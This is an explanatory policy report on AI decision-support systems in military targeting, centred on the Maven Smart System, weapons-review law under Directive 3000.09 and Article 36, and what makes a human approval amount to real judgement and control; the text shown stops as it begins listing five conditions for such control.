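# AI decision support in military headquarters: assurance, human control and accountability

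## What AI decision-support tools do in a military headquarters

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations, but leaves the decision to them. Armed forces have used computer decision aids since the 1970s. Specialists wrote the rules for the early systems by hand, whereas current ones learn patterns from large bodies of data (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). In a military headquarters, they identify vehicles in satellite pictures, combine the output of many sensors into one map, keep lists of possible targets, suggest which aircraft should attack which building, and summarise documents. All of these tasks can affect which places and people a force attacks, although none of them releases a weapon.

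The best documented example is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It is the US military's main AI-enabled platform for combining intelligence, managing targets and planning strikes. American forces relied on it in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and NATO allies also use it. Israel has its own tools, including Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender, which proposes people. The details of systems in daily military use remain largely secret, so most public information about Maven comes from the officials who buy it, the commanders who use it and the company that sells it.

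### One target, from suspicion to strike

Targeting means selecting and ranking targets and matching each with a suitable response. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides it into six phases, called the targeting cycle. The phases overlap, and staffs return to earlier ones when the situation changes. An invented case shows who does what. Satellite pictures show lorries beside a warehouse at the edge of a town, and someone in the headquarters suspects that an enemy brigade keeps its rockets there.

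In the first phase, before anyone has looked at the warehouse, the commander sets the operation's purpose (here, to stop rocket fire on a border city), which kinds of target come first, and who may approve what. The warehouse matters only in relation to these aims. American doctrine defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force might act against. NATO doctrine defines it more broadly, as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a capability to produce a specific effect, and the United States has entered a formal reservation on this point. Staffs who share a platform may therefore mean slightly different things by the "targets" on their lists.

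Target development, the second phase, is mainly the intelligence staff's job, and most of the new software is used in this phase. A computer-vision model, trained on labelled pictures of military equipment, scans the image and draws a yellow box round each possible target. The analyst confirms or rejects the label. Identifying a lorry proves little about the building behind it, so the analyst looks for other evidence in drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Fusion software puts these on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the journalist Katrina Manson's finding that the Maven installation at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can search and summarise the written reports.

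If the case holds up, a targeting officer opens an electronic folder on the warehouse with its location, function, imagery and any legal notes. The warehouse then moves through lists of nominated, candidate and validated targets to the ranked list that goes to the commander. One check, called vetting, asks the intelligence agencies whether the staff has understood the place correctly. It is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the agencies could not handle the volume. The commander is not bound by an agency's doubts. The other check, validation, applies to every candidate. A board checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that tell a force when it may fight. A separate no-strike list covers protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Software keeps and sorts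 the target lists. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that in Iran, Maven and a language model together could produce lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank the entries by strategic importance.

In the third phase, specialists work out which weapon would be suitable, how many are needed, and what else the explosion would damage. Working out the type and number of weapons is called weaponeering, and it relies on models of weapons effects whose inputs include the target's size and hardness and the weapon's angle of fall. Collateral damage estimation follows a set procedure that produces, among other things, an estimate of casualties. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the decision to strike must not rest on a mechanical or numerical process alone. According to CSIS, Maven shows the locations of civilians and friendly forces on the same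 screen as the target, and proposes and ranks the aircraft or launchers that could strike it. CSIS does not describe any machine-learning model in Maven that predicts civilian deaths.

In the fourth phase, the legal adviser, whom the Americans call the staff judge advocate, reviews the choice of targets and the forces assigned to them, although a good staff will have consulted the adviser long before. The commander then approves, rejects or amends the draft list. The warehouse may be one of hundreds of entries on that list, and more junior staff may already have done most of the reasoning about it. If the expected harm to civilians exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

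Units plan and carry out the attack in the fifth phase. By then the warehouse may have changed, so they must confirm that they have the right place and that it is still a valid target. A Maven user can order the strike from the same interface and watch the result through drone or satellite feeds. In the sixth phase, staff assess whether the weapon worked, what it damaged besides the target, and whether to attack again. According to Klare, Maven can review the damage reports and generate new target lists within minutes.

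The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which the staff has days. When a rocket launcher appears on a road and will be gone in an hour, the staff uses dynamic targeting and fits the same work into the time available. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general diligence but accept that the staff may know the target in less detail before a strike. Speed is most valuable in dynamic targeting, but the staff also has the least time to check a machine's suggestion.

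Most of the software discussed here is *targeting-adjacent*, meaning an intelligence or planning tool that releases no weapon but whose output feeds the choice of targets. Wood and colleagues separate systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, since the two raise different difficulties, but either kind can be targeting-adjacent. Palantir's MetaConstellation, which pools data from satellites, radars and other sensors, can alert users when conditions they have set are met. An alert that ten lorries have reached a warehouse does not nominate a target, but it may prompt an analyst to open a target folder. Whether a tool is targeting-adjacent depends on how it is used, and one platform can have many uses. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, an article on the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reports that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting.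 Maven is not targeting-adjacent in any useful sense when it is used for budgeting.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three duties in the law of war govern the decision about the warehouse. *Distinction* is the duty to attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse full of rockets qualifies because of its use. If the brigade moves the rockets out and a grocer moves in, the warehouse may well no longer qualify. Klare reports that American intelligence maps did not show a change of this kind at the school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit on 28 February 2026. The United States also counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, a reading that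 goes beyond the express words of the treaty definition and increases the number of possible targets.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose the estimate is that a strike on the warehouse would probably kill four people in the house next door. No formula can determine whether that is excessive, so the commander has to judge how losing these rockets would affect the enemy this week and whether that justifies the four deaths.

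*Precautions* are the practical steps attackers must take to protect civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that limit harm, give a warning unless surprise is necessary, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. In the warehouse case, this could mean checking the target again by drone, using a smaller bomb, or attacking at night when the road is empty.

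Decision-support tools supply information for applying all three rules. A detection model helps with distinction by picking out military lorries, and a population layer on the map helps with proportionality. A live video feed helps with precautions because it may reveal children near the target in time to stop the attack. But lorries look much the same whether they carry rockets or flour, and overhead images often don't show the most decisive facts about a building, which are who uses it now and for what.

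### Maven, from drone video to general platform

The name "Maven" covers two things. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, dating from 2017, with several lines of work, including models that recognise objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which users see the output of those models together with much else. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists six baseline capabilities:

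- battlespace management, built around a live map that all users share
- target management
- AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution
- computer-vision detections
- machine-assisted disclosure, which helps staff to decide what intelligence they may release to allies and to send it
- generative AI, meaning tools built on language models

The language-model tools include one for asking questions about uploaded documents, one for setting up assistants that draw on an organisation's own information, and one for building new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. Batir said they can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.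 A course of action is a complete option for carrying out a mission, put to a commander for decision.

Anthropic's model Claude did this work in Maven from late 2024. In 2026, in a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to drop limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. The Pentagon has since reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google to use their technology on classified networks. Palantir says its software can run on many different models. This is convenient for the buyer, but it also means that the model can change while the interface stays the same.

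The original plan covered only video. In 2017 American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch, so Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team under the Marine colonel Drew Cukor to analyze the footage with machine learning. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

The step from sorting video to finding targets came largely from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises worldwide. In 2020 its commander told it to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps", according to a talk by a general of the corps reported in MeriTalk (2024), and it began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early trial that summer in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images and suggested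 a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers checked the suggestion and agreed, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. This combined three steps of the targeting cycle, which used to pass between separate offices, into one digital process with a human confirmation in the middle.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the exercises based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and a visit to one development exercise. At least 21 companies took part, and the corps and its suppliers worked in 90-day rounds of building, testing and correcting. The exercises ranged from simple simulations to live fire against practice targets. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to adjust it. This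 is evidence for the method, but the correction depended heavily on users who knew the tool well enough to notice the problem and could reach its developers.

Few of the people who have joined since can have that kind of contact. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to bring Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the system had more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence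 budget.

The Marine Corps is one example of how access to Maven has grown. Until the autumn of 2026, its licence covered only certain commands, on one secret network. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that a new licence, which took effect on 1 October, opens the system to every command in the service, including the reserves, on any network a user is permitted to access. About 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the month before an August training summit, and the corps had already replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application.

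### How much faster, and who says so

In the most quoted claim about Maven, Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war that began in 2003. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff behind it, and many regard it as the most efficient in American military history. Probasco is an outside researcher who had unusual access, which gives the claim some weight. But Probasco set out to explain how the corps built the system and deliberately left out operational detail, so the comparison includes no target counts or error rates. It also compares the corps's performance in an exercise with the earlier cell's performance in a war. The headcounts may not cover the same work either, since the 20 do not include the engineers at 21 or more companies who kept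 the software running.

Claims about speed come mostly from inside the programme. An anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. No public measurement supports the implied fiftyfold gain. Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, claims more modestly that one system now does the work of "eight or nine", between which people used to move detections by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Stanley elsewhere put the number at "six, eight, ten". Whichever number is right, copying coordinates between systems by hand took time and introduced typing errors.

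CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. Defense Department officials report more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and both Stanley and the White House report 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These figures are a useful measure of the campaign's pace but a weak measure of the software, because the pace also depends on aircraft, munitions and preparation. Regional commands keep target databases and folders in peacetime for such a war, and the totals do not separate targets that Maven found in March from those that analysts had filed years earlier.

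Probasco reports that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one to pick or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people split that work evenly, with one person per decision, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

### The case for the tools

The argument for decision support starts with a shortage of analysts. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Cukor recalls that before these tools, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Analysts cannot review everything themselves, so without machine search, however imperfect, most of the material would go unread, including any evidence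 that a building was a clinic. Machines also process text, and officials say that Maven handles about six million pages a day.

The military argument for these tools is also about speed. Launchers and commanders move, so a force that takes six hours to act on a sighting will often hit an empty field, or a place that civilians have since entered. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds, so that leaders can decide "faster than the enemy can react". Officers who expect to fight a large and well-equipped opponent see slow decisions as a danger to their own troops.

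A less familiar argument for these tools is humanitarian. An analyst who can see the no-strike list, the population data and the latest drone video on one screen is less likely to overlook a protected building than one who has to check separate systems. Better location data also allows forces to use smaller weapons. Vetting may be the most promising case, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff ration it because they have too few analysts. Software that counts vehicles could free those analysts to consider what a building is for. CSIS partly supports this argument, writing that Maven can speed up targeting without reducing rigour or the quality of judgement.

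Whether that happens depends on whether a headquarters uses the hours it saves to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Nearly all the published goals and boasts are about striking more. Wood and colleagues list increased civilian harm among the main concerns about these systems. Nilza Amaral of the London policy institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that approval could become "a mere formality". The evidence from Iran is largely inconclusive so far. The White House called all 13,000 targets legitimate military ones, while the *New York Times* and other news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Neither account separates the effect of the software from that of the decision to strike so many targets so quickly.

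## Advice or weapon: which review rules apply

Before an armed force may use a new missile, engineers test it and lawyers check that it can be used lawfully. The software that put the warehouse on the target list may face no comparable check, because the main American rules apply only to weapons. The main treaty rule is wider, but states have not agreed on what else it covers.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and advisory

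There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The United States adopted its own in November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets", meaning choose and attack them, without further human input. The current version of the directive, from January 2023, keeps this test almost word for word.

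A person chooses the specific target of a semi-autonomous weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, treats that choice as the dividing line in the directive. A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship chosen by the crew that fired it is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its steering.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares the two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon executes a decision that people made beforehand in general terms, such as to attack any radar of a certain type. A decision-support system informs a particular decision that someone still has to make, and carries out no attack itself. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher, it attacks the bus, whereas the same mistake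 by a decision-support system kills people on the bus only if someone believes the output and acts on it.

| Label | Who picks the specific target | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon | Yes | Before development and again before fielding, with exceptions |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | A person | Yes | No |
| Decision-support system | A person, with the software's advice | No | No |

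The label depends on use as much as on engineering. The directive covers a recognition model built into a missile but not the same model on an analyst's screen. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons able to act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy forbids using them that way.

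Changing a setting can also change a weapon's class without its crew noticing. Americans for Responsible Innovation recounts that after a Patriot battery hit an allied Tornado jet in the 2003 Iraq war, the Army told crews to keep launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later, an officer ordered launchers to ready status, only as a preparation. That change triggered an automatic engagement and a second friendly-fire accident.

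### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to make unintended attacks rare and to limit their consequences. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive does not require this, and much of it describes how to get approval for weapons that work without a human operator in the loop.

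The testing rules require developers to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see what state the weapon is in and know how to switch it off. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources.

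Autonomous weapons also need senior review. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some autonomous ones, mainly those that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack under an operator's supervision.

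None of this applies to the system that produces the target list, because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such tools "structure the decision space before the human enters it". For example, a commander who is given forty buildings to consider will probably not think about any others. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think these tools receive little attention because people wrongly presume that they preserve human judgement, since they do not execute the use of force.

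Some rules still apply to advisory tools. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, for instance, require every AI capability to have well-defined uses and to be tested within them. But they don't designate an official who must approve a targeting tool before a headquarters starts using it.

### The revisions of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In late July Tan described the update as still pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The proposals below all respond to the directive's 2023 text.

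Other parts of the memorandum may matter more for advisory tools, because they apply whether or not the software is a weapon. In them, the White House ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems generally and standard methods for testing such AI.

Congress has addressed the subject in the yearly defence authorisation acts. Section 1533 of the act for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. For fiscal year 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much fuller text on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the text would write into law the directive's review process and the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the Pentagon has never clearly defined. It would also require ways for an operator to intervene or end an operation, manual control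 if the system fails, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses.

The Senate committee wrote this text for both autonomous weapons and military AI, and some parts suit advisory tools better than others. Manual control makes sense for a drone but very little sense for a ranked list, while the record-keeping duty would suit a target list well. The House committee's version is less detailed and would direct the Pentagon to update its own policy with many of the same issues in mind, leaving it more discretion. Neither version was law when Liang wrote that summer, and Liang called the Senate text's final passage uncertain.

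### Article 36

The treaty rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, under the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. Because the duty begins at the study stage, the state can still redesign or drop the project. Each state carries out its own reviews. No international body checks them, and states need not publish the results.

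The article binds only parties to the Protocol. Britain and Ukraine are parties, but the United States and Israel, the two countries whose targeting software is best known, are not. The United States reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. When an autonomous weapon goes to senior review, the Department of Defense's General Counsel helps coordinate that legal check. But this policy, too, uses the term "weapon systems", which is narrower than the treaty's phrase.

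For parties, it is unclear how far "means or method" extends. Blanchard and Bruun regard autonomous weapons as clearly subject to review but consider decision-support systems doubtful, especially when the new item is only a software component. They report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors the laws of war, treats a decision-support system as a means of warfare if it is built into a weapon platform, and as a method if it influences how a force uses its weapons. The ICRC's view carries weight but does not bind states, which have not yet dealt with the matter systematically.

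### The argument for review, and the argument against

The case for treating a recommending tool as a means or method of warfare can be set out in four steps:

1. Article 36 covers means and methods as well as weapons, so it can cover something that does no damage itself.
2. A method of warfare is a way of using weapons against an enemy, so whatever changes how a force uses its weapons changes its method.
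3. A tool that ranks targets changes what a force attacks, in what order and how fast.
4. A state that adopts such a tool therefore adopts a new method and must review it.

The second step is too broad, because weather forecasts, paper maps and staff college courses also change how a force uses its weapons, and nobody submits them for weapons review. Supporters of review therefore need a threshold. A plausible one is whether the tool does part of the legal judgement itself, for example by labelling a building as military or estimating how many civilians an attack would kill. A weather forecast does neither, so it would not need review. Some tools will still be hard to classify, just as some devices are hard to classify as weapons.

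Pace can change the character of targeting, even though staffs ranked targets long before they had computers. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in Geneva, argues that AI-enabled attacks can come so fast and in such numbers that meaningful precautions become difficult or impossible. If CSIS is right that Maven allowed ten times as many strikes in a day as before, it is hard to call the result the same practice.

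The opposing argument treats the tool as ordinary staff equipment:

1. Weapons review exists to examine things that apply force, because the law may forbid their effects.
2. A recommending tool only supplies information, and a person must accept it and act before anyone comes to harm.
3. The law of war already binds that person, and the bomb has had a review of its own.
4. The tool therefore needs no weapons review, any more than a radio does.

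Whether a person really decides depends on how the headquarters uses the software, and the software's design cannot guarantee it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that when operators passively approve a decision-support system's output, the system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon. They cite reports that Israel set up its Gospel system to make recommendations rapidly, with little friction before an attack, although a human still gave formal authorisation.

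The third step is also weaker than it seems, because reviewing the bomb does not check whether the target list contains the right buildings, and a legal duty does not help a commander who cannot see the error. Human Rights Watch describes such a commander as applying the law to a picture of the situation that may be wrong in ways the screen does not show.

Defenders of the staff-equipment view reasonably answer that these objections call for testing and sound procedure, which a force can demand without calling its software a weapon. A legal review without test results would be worth little. But testing measures whether a tool does what its designers intended, and that intention may be unlawful. Suppose a tool finds everyone who matches a profile of an enemy fighter, and the profile also fits men who only deliver food to the fighters. The tool could pass every accuracy test and still nominate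 civilians as targets. Finding that fault is a lawyer's job, and it is the strongest reason to hold a legal review of tools that do part of the legal judgement.

### Four cases

When a map layer uses a model to draw boxes round lorries in a satellite picture, the directive does not apply and the case for Article 36 review is weak. A box shows that something looks like a lorry, but not whether anyone may attack it, and an analyst can look at the same picture and disagree. Testing is enough unless other software uses the boxes as input without anyone checking them first.

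Each entry in a ranked target list combines a claim that a place is probably military with a judgement of how much it matters. To check an entry, an analyst has to go back to the intercepts and reports behind it. Blanchard and Bruun note that prioritisation affects which targets a user sees and concentrates on. The directive still does not apply, but on the ICRC's reading the list is a method of warfare. The two sets of rules differ most clearly here. When allies share a platform, Britain may have to carry out a legal review of software that American policy exempts.

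Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a worked example of a tool that lists options with weapons already paired. An analyst picks a target and asks for options, and the tool matches aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The tool offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of the harm to civilians. The analyst, the commander and the legal adviser must weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. The tool now directly affects the proportionality judgement and the choice of weapon, so the case for Article 36 review is strong.

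How the directive applies becomes arguable if the user can send the order from the same screen, as in Maven. One could describe the software and the launcher together as a semi-autonomous weapon, which would have to meet the testing rules but would not need senior review. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes that go further and connect the AI to fire control, so that it can point a weapon at the target automatically.

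A system that executes a target list unless someone objects is an autonomous weapon, because once activated it selects and attacks targets without further human action. A right of veto does not change this, since the directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. Its exceptions for supervised weapons cover the defence of bases and vehicles, not a campaign against a list of buildings, so senior review would apply. Article 36 would also apply to a state bound by it.

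The distinction between approval and objection is easy to administer because an inspector can see which one the software requires. But it is a poor guide to how carefully officers consider each entry. The directive does not apply to a headquarters that approves every entry after a glance, but it does apply to one whose officers study each entry for an hour and rarely object.

### What a review would examine

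A useful review would begin with the tool's stated use, because a tool that is safe for finding radar stations may be dangerous for finding people. It would then compare the tool's categories with the law. If the software labels a building "military", the reviewer needs to know whether that means a barracks or any factory that helps the enemy's economy, since American lawyers accept more such factories as lawful targets than most other lawyers do.

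The reviewer should next examine what the user can see and do. Several of the directive's requirements for weapons are easy to apply here: an interface that trained staff understand, auditable data sources and a clear way to switch the tool off. For a target list, the reviewer should also check whether each entry shows its sources, their dates and the system's confidence, and whether staff have the time and knowledge to reject it. Blanchard and Bruun suggest also examining the setting in which the force will use the tool, the tool's connections to other systems, and the rules on who may authorise what. Human Rights Watch adds the origin of the test data, because evidence from one war may not apply to another.

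Software changes after the review, so the force also needs a rule for reopening it. The Department of Defense already has one for autonomous weapons. A modified weapon needs new senior approval if it differs so substantially that it falls outside what the reviewers approved, and the directive lists five kinds of change. Each has a counterpart in advisory tools:

- **Algorithms:** a supplier replaces the language model behind the platform, as the Pentagon required when it ordered Claude out of its systems.
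- **Missions:** staff begin to use a document summariser to nominate targets.
- **Environments:** the force moves the tool to a new theatre. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Maven's early vision models had learned from Middle Eastern imagery, mainly of Afghanistan, and proved of little use over Ukraine until developers added pictures from there.
- **Target sets:** a tool built to find vehicles starts to look for people.
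- **Enemy countermeasures:** the enemy learns what the model looks for and builds decoys.

Advisory tools need a sixth trigger, a change in the human part of the process. If a headquarters cuts the time for approving a target from ten minutes to one, the main safeguard is weaker even though the code is unchanged.

A full review of every update would be unworkable for a system like Maven, whose developers improved it in 90-day rounds during the Army's exercises. Reviewers could instead approve a range of changes in advance and review the system again only when an update goes beyond that range. To do this, the force must know what its suppliers have changed. The White House has ordered agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House wrote this order to keep suppliers from interfering with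 military operations, but it would also help reviewers know when a new review is needed.

### Proposed remedies

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. The system would have to keep readable records of its reasoning and undergo legal review as a "means or method of warfare". The proposal is attractive because the Pentagon could adopt it by amending its own policy, without a treaty or a new law. The hardest requirement to meet is the review of every target at every stage, which at the pace of the Iran campaign would mean checking hundreds of targets a day, each several times.

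CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* also proposes to bring software under the directive, but it would cover fewer tools. It would count as an autonomous weapon any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. This definition includes the list that is carried out automatically but not the ranked list or the weapon pairings, as long as a person must approve them. The American military says requiring that approval is its current practice.

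Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require suppliers to show, before they win a contract, that their systems meet standards for robustness, oversight and explainability. Suppliers would also have to document each system's training data, known failures and suitable uses. These requirements would cover advisory tools however they are labelled. The group also proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous attack. That would do little for a headquarters, because its staff would have more than five seconds for each target even at the pace Army leaders hope for.

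Blanchard and Bruun describe three ways states could address decision support internationally. States could add it to the existing Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which would draw on a decade of expertise. But those talks concern systems that attack without human intervention, so they would either cover only the decision-support tools closest to weapons or become too broad. States could start a separate process, but this would take time and money, and the two sets of rules might conflict. Or they could keep the subject within broader discussions of military AI, which are flexible but tend to produce general statements. Blanchard and Bruun consider all three options defensible and recommend that states consider a separate process.

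The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI as a whole and so avoids the dispute over what counts as a weapon. It is not legally binding. Human Rights Watch criticises it and similar texts as high-level and abstract, and fears that talk of "responsibility" will obscure states' existing duties under international law.

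Human Rights Watch asks for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states ensure, among other things, that the tools are predictable, explainable and traceable, that they do not rely on unreliable or unlawfully gathered data, and that their speed and scale stay within what users can mentally handle. This would reverse the present burden of proof, because forces would have to show that a tool is fit before using it in war and could not learn from its mistakes on real people. Depending on what counts as a "basis" for a decision, the moratorium could also stop uses that may protect civilians, such as a map layer that shows a clinic beside the target. The countries that use these tools most have shown no sign of accepting a moratorium.

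### The cost of delay

The White House holds that earlier administrations slowed military AI with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals pressed ahead with little regard for human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing rapid adoption. CSIS argues on military grounds that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine, that the United States cannot keep up by deliberating, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". The humanitarian case for the tools also favors speed, because staff may miss protected buildings while they wait for tools that could help identify them.

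These burdens are serious, but some reviews impose more of them than others. A check before adoption takes no time from a commander during a war, but a rule that staff must re-examine each target at each stage does. The directive already varies the burden by exempting semi-autonomous weapons and close defence from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons. A similar scale could allow the map layer to be adopted on test results alone and require legal review only for tools that rank people and buildings or match them with bombs.

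Postponing the review also carries a risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that oversight becomes much harder to add once forces depend on a system and have built their doctrine around it, and Maven already has more than 100,000 users. The number of available reviewers may be the tightest constraint. Liang reports that the Senate text would give the Pentagon's operational test office more work in the same year the department proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. With so few testers, a broader review requirement would either cause the delays the White House wants to avoid or lead to checks too brief to find much.

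## What makes a human decision more than an approval

American policy exempts advisory tools from weapons review because a person still makes the decision. Much therefore depends on what that person does between reading a recommendation and approving it. *Human control* exists when a person's judgement, and not only that person's approval, determines whether force is used. A practical test is whether the person would probably have noticed that a recommendation was wrong and refused it. If not, the software in effect made the decision.

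### Four descriptions of the human role

Officials and campaigners use four phrases for the human role, often interchangeably. A human is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until a person approves. A human is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Both phrases describe a procedure that an inspector can verify by looking at how the software works, but neither covers what the person knows or thinks about.

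Directive 3000.09 sets the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which concerns the quality of the decision. A commander can exercise that judgment in advance by choosing where and when to release an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch and others who want a stricter rule use the phrase "meaningful human control", but states have not agreed on what it requires.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar separates judgement from control. Judgement means applying the law of war to the circumstances of a particular attack, while control means keeping the ability to intervene in time. A person can have one without the other, as when a pilot can abort a strike but does not know who is in the building, or a legal adviser objects only after the bomb has fallen. Villar thinks the international debate has concentrated on control and neglected judgement. Human Rights Watch notes with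 approval in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the draft text in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons does emphasise the role of humans in the use of force.

### Five conditions for control

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as telling the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system, and that AI has cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics,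 asked for more AI education across the armed forces and special training for people who work with targeting. The commission lists five witnesses, all from advocacy groups, research institutes or a university, so it did not hear from anyone now running a targeting cell.

Their testimony and a corroboration rule Israel used before the Gaza war suggest five conditions under which an approval counts as control.

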